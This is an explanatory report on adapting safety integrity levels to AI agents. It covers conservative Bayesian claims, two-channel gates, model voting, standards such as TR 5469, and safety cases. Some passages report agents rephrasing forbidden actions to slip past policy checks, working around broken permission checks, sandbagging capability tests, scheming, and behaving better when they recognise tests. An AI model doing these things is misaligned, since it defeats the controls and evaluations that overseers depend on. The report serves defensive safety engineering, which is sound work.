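Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that a proof's specification and assumptions are right. Without tests, the assessor has to allow for the worst case, in which the system always fails if they are wrong. The assessor can then claim a probability of failure on demand no lower than 1%, which is the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. SIL 4 requires a probability below 0.01%, so reaching it this way would require more than 99.99% confidence in the specification and assumptions.

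A proof is much more valuable in combination with tests, because it can justify the strong prior belief that conservative Bayesian inference needs. The same method gives these worst-case figures for the chance of failure on the next demand:

| Confidence in the specification and assumptions | No tests | After 1,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10⁻¹ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 99% | 10⁻² | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
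| 99.9% | 10⁻³ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ |

The table treats the assumptions as either right or wrong for good. Many assumptions instead hold most of the time and fail occasionally. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this case. If a proof shows that a system is safe within its world model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the system stays safe for n steps with probability at least

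(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the model behind the database agent's proof is wrong in one task in 10,000, the formula guarantees only a 48% chance of completing a year's 7,300 tasks without harm, the same chance as for an unproved agent that fails that often. The true chance may be much higher, because a wrong model does not always lead to harm, but the proof cannot show how much higher.

To claim a smaller ε, the company has to gather evidence about the assumptions, which can be easier than testing the agent. A script can check every minute that the agent's account still lacks permission to delete records, and a simple monitor can stop work if that changes. A proof about a script the agent wrote also stays valid when the model or prompt changes, whereas testing of the agent would have to start again. A proof about a network has to be repeated after retraining, but a computer can do that.

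A proof about the truck's braking would leave the camera as the main source of doubt. For the truck to reach SIL 2 on the hourly scale, the engineers would still have to show that harm from the camera missing a person occurs less than once in a million hours, and no current proof about a neural network can show that.

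## Can a simpler protective system carry the claim instead of the agent?

In the chemical plant, nobody had to show that the control system was reliable, because the SIL applied only to the separate device that shut the valve. A company can likewise leave an AI agent ungraded and assign the SIL to a simple device that can force a safe state whatever the agent does.

Suppose the database agent attempts an unapproved deletion in one task in 10,000, or 0.73 times a year at 7,300 tasks a year. A separate program, the gate, refuses deletions that lack a recorded approval. If the company will tolerate one unapproved deletion in 1,000 years, the gate may fail on at most (1/1,000) ÷ 0.73, or about one attempt in 730, which is in the SIL 2 range.

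By the rule of three, about 2,200 tests of the gate without a failure would support that figure. However, the tests would have to resemble the deletions that the agent will attempt in use. Nobody knows what mix of deletions that will be, and it may change with every new model. A gate with no dangerous fault would avoid the problem, because it would block every unapproved deletion however the agent attempted it.

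### A complex channel and a possibly perfect one

The value of such a gate depends on how sure the assessor is that it has no faults. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) worked out the mathematics in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, prompted by the shutdown system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Its main protection software has about 100,000 lines of code, too many to plausibly claim that it has no faults. A second, hard-wired system is much simpler and does much less. Either system can shut down the reactor on its own.

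Call the complex system channel A and the simple one channel B. For A, assessors estimate P_A, the probability that it fails on a random demand. For B, they estimate P_B, the probability that it is imperfect, which means that at least one possible demand would make it fail dangerously. Each demand then falls into one of four cases:

| | B is perfect | B is imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| A works | Safe | Safe |
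| A fails | Safe | Possibly unsafe |

Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst in the last case, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. The chance of system failure is therefore at most the chance that A fails and B is imperfect. B either has a fault or doesn't, and this stays the same from one demand to the next. Learning that B has a fault somewhere gives no information about whether A will fail on this particular demand, so the two probabilities multiply:

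P(system fails) ≤ P_A × P_B

Two failure probabilities would not multiply in this way, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose one demand in 100 is hard, and each channel fails on a tenth of the hard demands and on none of the easy ones. Each channel then fails on one demand in 1,000, and multiplying gives one joint failure in a million. But both channels fail on one hard demand in 100, which is one demand in 10,000 overall. In general, the chance that both fail is

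P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where θ is a channel's chance of failing on a given demand. The covariance measures how far the two channels find the same demands hard. In this example it is 99 times as large as the product, and in practice assessors rarely know it. A claim about imperfection removes the covariance, at the price of assuming that an imperfect B is useless.

### The common-cause term

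Assessors do not know P_A and P_B exactly, and their doubts about the two may be linked. If A fails in testing because its developers misread a requirement, an assessor may suspect that B's developers misread it too. Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared doubts into one term, C, and assume that the system always fails if a shared problem exists:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

C covers mistakes in the safety requirements, sensors that both channels use, and any mechanism that coordinates them. The textbook chapter *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* works through an example with C = 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³ for each channel:

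10⁻⁵ + (1 − 10⁻⁵) × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

This result is in the SIL 4 band on the demand scale, although the evidence for each channel supports only 10⁻³. More than nine-tenths of the result comes from C, so improving either channel would hardly change it. Littlewood and Rushby's example uses a more cautious 10⁻² for B and gives about 2 × 10⁻⁵. They chose 10⁻⁵ for C partly because guidance for British nuclear plants recommends that limit for claims about common-cause faults.

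An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 illustrates a common-cause failure. Two engines stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A fault in the computer controlling fuel transfer kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device measured the fuel level and could raise an alarm, but the aircraft's warning system ignored that alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. A health check wrongly passed one of them, which disabled both the fuel transfer and the backup alarm.

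C is a crude way to handle linked doubts, and Littlewood and Rushby describe an alternative, which is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". With this method, an assessor who is 95% confident that P_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that P_B is below 10⁻⁴ can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later returned to this problem in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, for a channel B that is only "quasi-perfect".

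Even if channel B has been proved correct, the claim needs to allow for some chance that it is imperfect. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, Burns and Littlewood recall a 1994 proof about the timing of messages on a data network used in cars. Engineers relied on the proof for at least 20 million vehicles before researchers found a flaw in 2007. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of P_B between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for a simple, thoroughly analysed channel.

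### A gate in front of the database

The database agent works all day, so its claim needs the hourly scale. Burns and Littlewood show that the same reasoning applies to failure rates, and Littlewood and Rushby extend it to a monitor that watches a working system:

dangerous failure rate ≤ M + F_A × P_B

F_A is the rate at which the agent attempts unapproved deletions, P_B is the probability that the gate is imperfect, and M is the rate of failures from anything the two share. With 15-minute tasks and a negligible M, the formula gives these limits:

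| Tasks with an unapproved attempt | P_B = 10⁻² | P_B = 10⁻³ | P_B = 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ (no level) | 4 × 10⁻⁶ (SIL 1) | 4 × 10⁻⁷ (SIL 2) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ (SIL 1) | 4 × 10⁻⁷ (SIL 2) | 4 × 10⁻⁸ (SIL 3) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ (SIL 2) | 4 × 10⁻⁸ (SIL 3) | 4 × 10⁻⁹ (SIL 4) |

Using the gate greatly reduces the testing the agent needs. Showing SIL 2 for the agent alone takes 12 million clean tasks, whereas showing that it attempts an unapproved deletion in fewer than one task in 10,000 takes only 30,000 clean tasks. The gate provides the rest of the claim, and its code stays the same when the model changes.

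A gate inside the database would catch deletions that a gate reading the agent's commands would miss, because every change has to pass through the database. In the reconstruction of the Replit incident, for example, a test suite wiped the production records although the agent had typed no deletion command. With the gate in the database, the agent's own account would have no right to delete or overwrite production records. Only the gate's account would have that right, and it would act only on records on an approved list.

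Harm can also come from several steps that each look innocent. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) calls these mosaic actions. For example, an agent could rename the customer table as a scratch table and then delete it. A gate that protects tables by name would allow both steps, so its rule has to protect the records themselves, whatever their table is called.

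Unlike reactor software, agents can also react to the gate. Bellay and colleagues warn that an agent may first reject a forbidden action, then keep rephrasing it until it gets past the policy. The formula covers repeated attempts, because it assumes that an imperfect gate always fails. But it doesn't cover an agent that attempts the deletion only after noticing a hole. Such an agent would make few attempts when tested behind a sound gate, so the measured F_A would be too low for the case that matters, when the gate has a hole. This is a realistic concern, because Anthropic's monitoring caught Claude Mythos 5.1 working around broken permission checks. The company could keep the gate's code and settings out of the agent's reach, and also test the agent with a gate that has a visible hole.

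### Rules that existing tools enforce

Several research tools already check an agent's actions against rules while it runs. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, summarise their results:

| Tool | How it works | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Developers write rules in a small special-purpose language | Stopped unsafe actions in over 90% of cases with coding agents, and all hazardous actions in tests with embodied agents |
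| Agent-C | A solver enforces rules about the order of actions | No violations on retail and airline benchmarks |
| ShieldAgent | Software extracts checkable rules from policy documents | 90.1% rule recall |

The difference between 90% and 100% matters more here than in an ordinary benchmark. If a tool has let even one unsafe action of the relevant kind through, it is certainly imperfect, so P_B is 1 and the formula gives no reduction in risk. Users of a 90% tool can still claim the tenfold reduction measured in tests, worth one SIL band, but only for situations like those tested. A tool with a clean record might be perfect, but a benchmark can't show that the chance of a hidden fault is as low as 10⁻³. Showing that requires a simple design and a proof or similarly thorough analysis.

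### Hazards that a gate cannot recognise

This arrangement works only under certain conditions. There has to be a safe state, a program has to be able to recognise the hazard, and every relevant action has to pass through the check. The database agent can meet all of these, but many other agents cannot:

| Agent and hazard | Safe state | Can a program recognise the hazard? | Does every action pass the check? |
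|---|---|---|---|
| Database agent deletes records without approval | Records left unchanged | Yes, by comparing the request with the approvals | Yes, if the database enforces it |
| Warehouse truck hits a person | Truck stopped | Only if a sensor detects the person | Yes, if the check controls the brakes |
| Driverless car crashes on a motorway | None that is always safe, since stopping in a lane is dangerous | Partly | Yes, if the check controls the steering and brakes |
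| Assistant gives subtly wrong medical advice | Advice withheld | No | Yes, if the assistant cannot contact the user another way |

Without a dependable safe state, a false alarm can be as dangerous as a missed one. In 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were struggling to recover from a stall when a monitor triggered a reset that temporarily blanked their main instruments. The monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees a second as faulty data, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor worked as specified. Its designers had chosen a poor indicator of the fault it was meant to detect, so proving that the code met its specification would not have helped.

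They conclude that it makes no sense to call the match between an indicator and a real event perfect or imperfect. An indicator works in only some cases, so it has a reliability, and the problem of hard demands returns.

Suppose an AI assistant recommends doses to hospital pharmacists, and one recommendation in 1,000 is dangerously wrong. A simple rule can reject any dose above the maximum for the drug. If the rule catches 60% of the dangerous errors, the rate of dangerous advice falls only to one in 2,500, even if the rule's code is flawless. It would miss, for example, a normal dose that would harm a patient with failing kidneys. The hospital could add a rule about kidney function and then others, but rules cover only errors that somebody has thought of. A second model could also review the advice, but nobody could plausibly claim that a model is perfect.

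### Three layers for language-model agents

Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single check can make a language-model agent safe, because the necessary information arrives at different times. Their example is a robot in a care home. A carer tells it to visit three rooms, see whether the residents need water, and leave them alone during rest periods. They propose three layers of checks and assign each an illustrative probability of doing its job:

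| Layer | What it checks | When | Assumed probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Does the plan match the request, the rules and ethical limits? | Before the robot observes anything | 0.95 |
| Operational | Is the robot in conditions it is approved for? | Once its sensors report | 0.90 |
| Functional | Do speed, distance and force stay within limits? | While it moves | 0.92 |

These figures are loosely based on published results for other systems, including AgentSpec's for the 0.95. Nobody has built the three layers together and measured them.

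The robot is safe only if all three layers succeed, so adding layers does not reduce the risk as it does with channels A and B, either of which can shut down the reactor. In the worst case, the layers' failure probabilities of 5%, 10% and 8% add up to 23%, which gives the paper's most cautious figure, a 77% chance of safety. If the layers fail independently, the chance is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.92, or about 79%. The most favourable figure, about 86%, assumes that each layer removes difficult cases before they reach the next. Even then the system fails about 14% of the time, while SIL 1 on the demand scale requires less than 10%.

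Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that one language model may underlie several layers and make them fail together. If each layer's failure probability stays the same, this makes the 77% too pessimistic, because failures that coincide spoil fewer runs than failures that occur separately. The effect is the opposite for two channels that guard against the same hazard, where coinciding failures are the main danger.

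Independence is more of a problem for the evidence. Each step of an agent's work depends on earlier steps, so standard statistical methods do not apply to its records. Bensalem and colleagues list this as an open problem. They also make an arithmetic mistake. One "lower bound" is 0.830, which is higher than the 0.826 they calculate as the exact value, because it leaves out the correction for all three layers failing at once. A second formula they call exact gives 0.857, so the assumed inputs cannot all be true.

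The case for three layers is reasonable for a robot with many possible hazards, but weaker for a claim about one hazard. When a deletion request reaches the database, the gate already has the list of records and the approvals, which is all the information needed to decide on the request.

### Voting among several models

If no simple rule can recognise the hazard, a developer might have several models answer and take the majority view. Engineers have tried this with ordinary programs since the 1970s, calling it N-version programming. Its main drawback used to be the cost of writing each version separately, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions cheap and revived interest in it.

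The 27 versions in Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* often failed together, although Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, describe them as individually extremely reliable. Burns and Littlewood add that majority voting among three versions still brought a considerable benefit on average. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, agree that diversity helps, but find it hard to establish how reliable any particular system is.

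In *More Agents, More Reliable*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested majority voting among language models. Each model read saved web pages from the European Chemicals Agency and listed the official hazard statements for a substance. An answer counted as correct only if the whole list matched. Three models each processed nine substances ten times, giving 267 valid runs after three technical errors. A program then kept every statement that a majority of the models had reported.

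The vote goes wrong if at least two models fail, which has probability Φ, or if the voting program itself fails, which has probability V:

P(system fails) = V + (1 − V) × Φ

V plays the same role here as C in Littlewood and Rushby's formula, and adding models cannot reduce it. The probabilities in the table assume that four-fifths of requests concern substances with more than one hazard statement. The ranges reflect different prior beliefs and do not include sampling error.

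| System | Failed runs | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 87 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Majority vote, from its own results | 1 of 90 | 1.2% to 5.0% |
| Majority vote, calculated from the separate models | – | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| The same calculation if the voter fails 5% of the time | – | 8.3% to 10.8% |

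Voting protected the system from its weakest model but did not clearly beat the best one. If the voter failed 5% of the time, the system would be about as unreliable as the middle model. If it failed 10% of the time, the system would be worse, with a failure probability of 13% to 16%. The one failed vote was due to the combining rule. A server error had removed Gemini's answer, so the rule required the two remaining models to agree, and one of them had left out a statement.

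The experiment provides little evidence about shared errors. If the two weaker models had failed independently, both would have failed in about three runs, but this never happened. However, all of Gemini's failures came from one substance and all of Qwen's from three others. Only seven substances had more than one statement, so there was a 4 in 7 chance of no overlap. Tunctürk and colleagues call this weak evidence.

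The replicated agent incidents of Wang and colleagues are a larger sample and suggest the opposite. If harm had been equally likely in every session, at about one in four, only one or two of the 108 replications would have had no harm in any of their 15 sessions, but 51 had none. Harm largely occurred in the same situations across models, which makes the covariance large.

A hospital that used a second model to review medical advice would therefore have to test the pair as one system. To show that fewer than one recommendation in 10,000 is dangerously wrong after review, the hospital would need about 30,000 recommendations without a dangerous error. Experts would spend 5,000 hours judging them at ten minutes each, and would have to start again when either model changed.

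## Can a disciplined development process stand in for a measured failure rate?

The claim for the gate in front of the database depends on how sure an assessor is that the gate has no faults, and test runs alone cannot show that it has none. Most of the confidence has to come from how engineers specified, wrote and checked the gate's software. IEC 61508 already accepts this kind of evidence for ordinary software, and AI developers might reasonably ask for an equivalent.

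### The record of aviation software

Software failures start with human mistakes, so methods that prevent or catch those mistakes should make failures rarer. The best evidence that they do comes from airliners. Daniels and Tudor report that about 27,000 commercial jets are in service, and that no aircraft has been lost on a passenger flight because software developed to DO-178B, the 1992 predecessor of DO-178C, failed to implement its requirements correctly.

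If each jet flies 3,000 hours a year, the fleet flies a billion hours in about 12 years. By the rule of three, a billion hours without such a loss puts the rate below 3 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. No test before service could have supported a figure that low. But this rate is an average over many programs, and it counts only lost aircraft. Pilots and backup systems may have kept some faults from becoming accidents, and Daniels and Tudor acknowledge that software contributed to a few accidents and in-flight upsets.

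Aviation regulators disagree about how far to trust a disciplined development process. At a meeting that either Daniels or Tudor attended, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) said it would not accept such a process as the only protection against a single error disabling all flight controls. EASA never formally issued the draft text behind this position, and the US Federal Aviation Administration disagrees with it about whether separately written software is the solution.

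### From defects to failure rates

Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, objects that nobody has shown a reliable correlation between following a development-process model and product quality. He prefers mathematical methods, which demonstrably remove whole classes of error, but holds that no approach can support claims of ultra-low failure rates. The safety specialists Felix Redmill and John McDermid have also criticised the link between SILs and development methods. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that certifying airliner software by its development process "falls far short of providing the assurance needed".

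Developers can count defects but not how often each will cause a failure. According to Ladkin, good practice in 2005 left less than one defect per 1,000 lines of delivered code. The best result Ladkin knew of was from the British company Praxis, which recorded 0.22 defects per 1,000 lines, or about six defects, in a 27,000-line system for landing helicopters on ships. If each of six defects causes a failure once in 5,000 years, the program fails about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour, which is in the SIL 2 band. If one of them causes a failure once a month, the rate is 10,000 times higher, although the defect count is the same.

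Daniels and Tudor reply that nearly thirty years of service since 1993 have shown that the process is sufficient, and that methods have improved. They describe a 2018 trial at Warwick University in which engineers planted 48 errors in the requirements and designs of automotive software. Human review, a commercial tool and a tool from Tudor's company each found all 48. Tudor's tool was 60% to 80% faster and also found an error that nobody had planted. By the rule of three, finding 48 out of 48 shows at 95% confidence that a method misses at most about 6% of errors like these. The trial does not show how often a missed error would cause harm.

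The aviation record is strong evidence for the process as a whole, in an industry with experienced developers and many other protections. It can justify a favourable prior belief about the next program developed the same way. But we cannot tell from it which of the 71 objectives for the most critical software matter most. Developers of learned models have to replace several of these objectives, so they cannot know how much of the record still applies.

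### What a trained network has instead of a design

The good record also covers only the step from written requirements to working code. Daniels and Tudor call requirements the weak link. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, for example, the software correctly implemented a requirement that made it push the nose down after a sensor failed. A trained network has no written requirement for each behaviour. Its training data take that role, so specifying what the system should do, the weak link, becomes a larger part of the work.

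Requirements tracing links each safety requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. For the warehouse truck, nobody can trace "stop for a crouching person" to particular parameters in the network. The proposed substitute is to trace hazards to data. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is the Indian edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469, with identical text. It lists four checks, which for the truck would be roughly these:

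1. The data include every dangerous scenario in the hazard analysis, such as a person crouching.
2. For each scenario, they cover the reasonable variations in lighting, clothing and surroundings.
3. Each variation has enough examples, and the examples differ from one another.
4. The network's results stay the same when an image changes in ways that a person would consider unimportant.

The first three checks show that the developers looked for each known hazard, but not that the network learned to handle it, because only the fourth involves running the network. In an ordinary program, engineers can usually design and check each protection separately. In a network, adding training pictures of crouching people may change how it responds to people carrying ladders.

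Code review has a similar problem, because a reviewer cannot find a rule for stopping by reading a network's parameters. The reviewer can instead read a record of how the network was trained, including the data, labels, settings and software versions. In an example from TR 5469, two people label each road image independently and a third relabels a random tenth of them. IET recommends keeping data, algorithms and outside libraries under the same version control as the rest of the system. These records can expose wrong labels or unauthorised changes, but not what the network learned from correct data. The labellers may also overlook the same half-hidden person, just as separate programming teams make the same mistakes. A developer could measure how well the checks work by planting wrong labels, as the Warwick trial did with design errors.

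Structural coverage shows which parts of a program the tests have run. An untested branch in ordinary code is a useful warning, but a typical network has almost no branches, so processing one photograph may run all of its code. Engineers can instead divide the possible inputs into regions and test each one. Suppose the truck's engineers list ten kinds of pallet, six lighting conditions, five postures and four floor surfaces, which makes 1,200 combinations. Sixty well-chosen tests can include every pair of values from different lists. They might reveal a serious gap, but even if all 60 succeed and represent real use, they only support a claim that the failure probability is below about 5%. With 300 tests of each combination and no failures, or 360,000 tests, the engineers could claim a probability below 1% for each combination. They would still have no evidence about a feature that nobody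 listed, such as shiny wrapping.

The usual development methods are still useful for the code around the network. TR 5469 reviews IEC 61508's software tables and concludes that most of the methods apply at least partly to AI systems. Coding standards, for example, work for the libraries that run a network but are very difficult to apply to the trained model.

### How TR 5469 combines technology and use

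TR 5469 combines its three technology classes, from class I (existing standards are enough) to class III (no suitable methods are known), with a usage level. The level depends on the AI's role, which the database can illustrate:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions in the safety system | A model decides whether to block a deletion |
| A2 | Is in the safety system but makes no decisions | A model looks for signs that the gate is malfunctioning |
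| B1 | Is used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A model writes the gate's rules |
| B2 | Is used only in development, with no automatic decisions | A model suggests tests for the gate |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | An agent's attempted deletions create demands on the gate |
| D | Is outside the safety function and cannot affect it | An agent works in isolation, with no route to the gate or the database |

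At usage level D, existing standards are enough for all three classes of AI. At levels A1 to C, Class II AI must meet additional requirements suited to the level, Class III AI has no accepted route, and AI of any class may not learn during operation.

A large language model acting as an agent probably belongs in class III at present, because nobody has identified methods that make its behaviour dependable enough for a safety function. If the company's claim for the database takes credit for the agent rarely attempting an unapproved deletion, the claim relies on the agent, which is then at level C with no accepted route. If the company assumes that the agent may attempt a deletion at any moment, and prevents the agent from interfering with the gate, the company has a case for level D, with the claim depending entirely on the gate.

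TR 5469 doesn't assign a failure rate to any class or usage level. It lets developers calculate a statistical limit on a system's errors for a stated distribution of inputs, but leaves each project to set the required limit.

### IEC 61508 above SIL 1

IEC 61508 does not rule out AI above SIL 1, although some engineers believe it does. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the chip maker Analog Devices, says the 2010 edition is neutral on AI at SIL 1 and does not recommend it at any higher level. But the entry in IEC's software table is titled "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", as reproduced in TR 5469, so it covers using AI to correct faults, not every learned component. "Not recommended" is also weaker than a ban, because developers may use such a technique if they can justify it to the assessor.

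No new edition has changed this yet. IEC registered the final text of the revised software part on 1 June 2026, but the 2010 edition was still in force in early December. IEC states in a note to the 2025 draft of the general part that the SIL concept can apply to the hardware that runs AI of any class, including class III. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise a SIL 3 computer running a language model, even though the SIL would describe how often the computer fails dangerously, not how often the model gives a dangerous answer.

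A company that buys a language model usually has no detailed records of how the model was developed. For ready-made software, an informative annex to the 2010 edition offers a statistical method based on failure-free operation. The table that Daniels and Tudor reproduce requires 30 million hours for SIL 2 at 95% confidence, ten times the earlier figure, because it uses the strictest end of the band. An agent that performs a million 15-minute tasks a day would run for that many hours in 120 days. But the usual conditions for a "proven in use" claim would apply, and frequent model updates would make them hard to meet.

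European railway engineers are starting with uses of AI that are peripheral to safety. The working group drafting an amendment to their software standard, *Railway Applications*, plans to give examples of AI in areas that are not safety-critical. It also plans to clarify that the table of software design methods does not strictly apply to support tools.

### Standards and guidance for AI

The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series will cover largely the same topics as TR 5469 in three parts. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes the first part as requirements for use alongside existing safety standards, and BSI's *Artificial intelligence* describes the second as guidance. The third part gives examples. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* lists it as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026. If IEC publishes its new edition before the series is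 finished, developers of class II AI will have to wait for the additional requirements that the edition relies on.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends two standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a processor fault. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but whose design is inadequate, such as a network that never learned to recognise a crouching person. ISO considers AI too varied and fast-moving for detailed requirements to ensure an acceptably low risk, so the document gives guidance on data, testing, retraining and monitoring to help each project build its own safety argument.

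UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, requires a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to its 2019 draft, conformance does not guarantee a safe vehicle. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, provides a template for the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. Its six stages are scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. EASA's 2024 guidance adds data and training management to the usual development cycle, an approach it calls "learning assurance". The guidance covers AI that assists people or works with them.

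| Document | Failure rate or process? | Does it cover language-model agents? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Process, with optional statistics | Not specifically; its detailed examples are a car and a warehouse robot |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 (draft) | Process | In principle, since the third part covers all AI unless it states otherwise |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Process; each project argues for its own targets | Only as part of a vehicle's on-board systems |
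| UL 4600 | Process; the developer sets and justifies the targets | No |
| AMLAS | Process; each project sets its own performance requirements | No; it was designed mainly for models trained on labelled data |
| EASA's guidance | Process, alongside existing failure targets for aircraft systems | Not specifically |

None of these six documents shows that a particular set of methods will keep a learned model within a particular SIL band. Software developed under DO-178B had time to build up a long service record, but the oldest of these documents dates only from 2020. Waymo's mileage is evidence about one company's cars and methods, and another developer can't use it as evidence for its own system just by following the same standard.

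### The file for a warehouse truck

TR 5469 gives the example of a mobile robot similar to the warehouse truck. Cameras send images to a network that estimates the distance to each point in view. An ordinary program turns the distances into a three-dimensional picture, checks for a safety violation and stops the motor if it finds one. The network does not have to recognise people, so an unusual posture matters less, although shiny wrapping might still cause errors in its distance estimates. TR 5469 puts the network in class II at level A1 and leaves everything else to existing standards.

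Suppose the hazard analysis requires SIL 2 on the hourly scale. If the engineers follow the process to the end, the assessor will hold a file like this:

| Document | What it shows | Figures it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and safety requirements | When the truck must stop, and how reliably | The required SIL |
| Classification record | Why the network is class II at level A1 | None |
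| Hardware analysis | How often cameras, computers and brakes break down | A dangerous failure rate per hour |
| Records for the ordinary code | Traced requirements, reviews and coverage | Coverage percentages |
| Data specification | Which data correspond to each hazard | Required numbers of examples |
| Labelling report | Who labelled the images, and how often they disagreed | An estimated rate of wrong labels |
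| Training record | How to reproduce the network, and what could have gone wrong in training | Settings and versions |
| Test report by region | How the network performs in each combination of conditions | Limits on the failure probability |
| Site validation report | Whether the whole truck stops correctly in the warehouse | Stops, misses and false alarms |
| Monitoring and change plan | What will lead to retraining, and which tests must follow | Limits that trigger action |
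| Safety case | How all this evidence supports the claim | Depends on the argument |

Suppose the test report contains the 360,000 clean tests, the 1,200 combinations are equally common in the warehouse, and the truck meets a person 12 times an hour. The tests put the failure probability below about 8 × 10⁻⁶ per encounter, or 10⁻⁴ per hour if every miss counts as dangerous. SIL 2 requires less than 10⁻⁶ per hour. The engineers could run 36 million clean tests instead, or argue that the rest of the file justifies a limit 100 times lower than the tests show. With ordinary software, IEC 61508 lets assessors accept the development process without measuring the failure rate. For the network, they would have to do this without a record of how systems built with the same methods have performed in service.

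The database company could assemble a similar file for its gate from conventional documents alone. For the language model behind the agent, the company would have the version number, the prompt, the list of permissions, the vendor's safety report and its own test results. It would have no data specification linked to the hazard of unapproved deletion, because the vendor trained the model before the company defined that hazard.

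## What can a safety case or a risk model show for a general-purpose agent?

The last document in the warehouse truck's file was a safety case, the argument that connects the other evidence to the claim. Developers of language models have been strongly interested in safety cases since 2024, and a company that rents a model depends heavily on the developer's safety case. Such a case is hard to write for a general-purpose agent because nobody has fully listed the hazards.

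### A safety case for one hazard

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual structure of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence, such as a test result or a proof, establishes facts. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Whoever writes the case splits a large claim into smaller ones until there is evidence for each.

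Suppose the database company claims that its agent, at 7,300 tasks a year, will cause less than one unapproved deletion in 1,000 years. Its safety case might look like this:

| Smaller claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent attempts an unapproved deletion in fewer than one task in 10,000 | The tests use the same model, prompt and mix of tasks as real work | 30,000 tasks without an attempt |
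| Every change to production records passes through the gate | Only the gate's account has permission to change them | A script that checks the permissions every minute |
| The chance that the gate has a dangerous fault is at most one in 1,000 | The gate is simple enough to prove correct, and outside reviewers agreed that the proof covers the right property | The proof, the review and the test record |

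Together, these claims imply at most 7,300 × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 7.3 × 10⁻⁴ unapproved deletions a year, or about one every 1,400 years.

The table needs its middle column, though it might look convincing with that gap, because 30,000 clean tasks are weak evidence of how the agent will perform next month if the vendor replaces the model tomorrow. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, found the same gap in a published template for AI safety cases. The template supports the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly with evidence, without an argument connecting the two.

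An assistant for general office work would need a table like this for each hazard, plus a claim that the list of hazards is complete. Often there is also no agreed standard for a correct result. Lee and colleagues note that developers then tend to argue that the AI is no worse than the people or software it replaces, which nobody ever formally certified. This comparison gives a failure rate only if someone has measured the rate for those people or that software.

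### Unable, prevented or unwilling

Developers mostly argue that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm, that safeguards would prevent it, or that the model is not disposed to cause it.

Testers can support a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability by trying hard to elicit it and failing. By the rule of three, 300 failed attempts put the success rate below 1% with 95% confidence, but only for attempts like theirs. Somebody with better tools or a better prompt might succeed. The model may also be hiding its ability, as GPT-6 Astra could when testers told it to underperform. The argument is most convincing when the model falls far short of what the harm requires, in which case a precise success rate is unnecessary. It may no longer hold once the developer releases a more capable model.

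An argument about safeguards is the easiest kind to quantify, because testers can count the demands on a safeguard, as they can for the valve. If a safeguard stops all of 3,000 planted harmful actions, they can claim SIL 3 on the demand scale for actions like those. If it is a simple gate, they can also estimate the chance that it has no dangerous fault.

Arguments about a model's disposition can also include a measured rate, but that rate is harder to trust. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Training the models to reason about written safety rules reduced the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. If each test situation counted as a demand, a rate just under 1% would be in the SIL 2 band. But a model that recognises the tests may behave better in them than in real use.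 A measured rate is easier to defend for ordinary mistakes, which don't depend on whether the model recognises a test.

### Arguments written after the model exists

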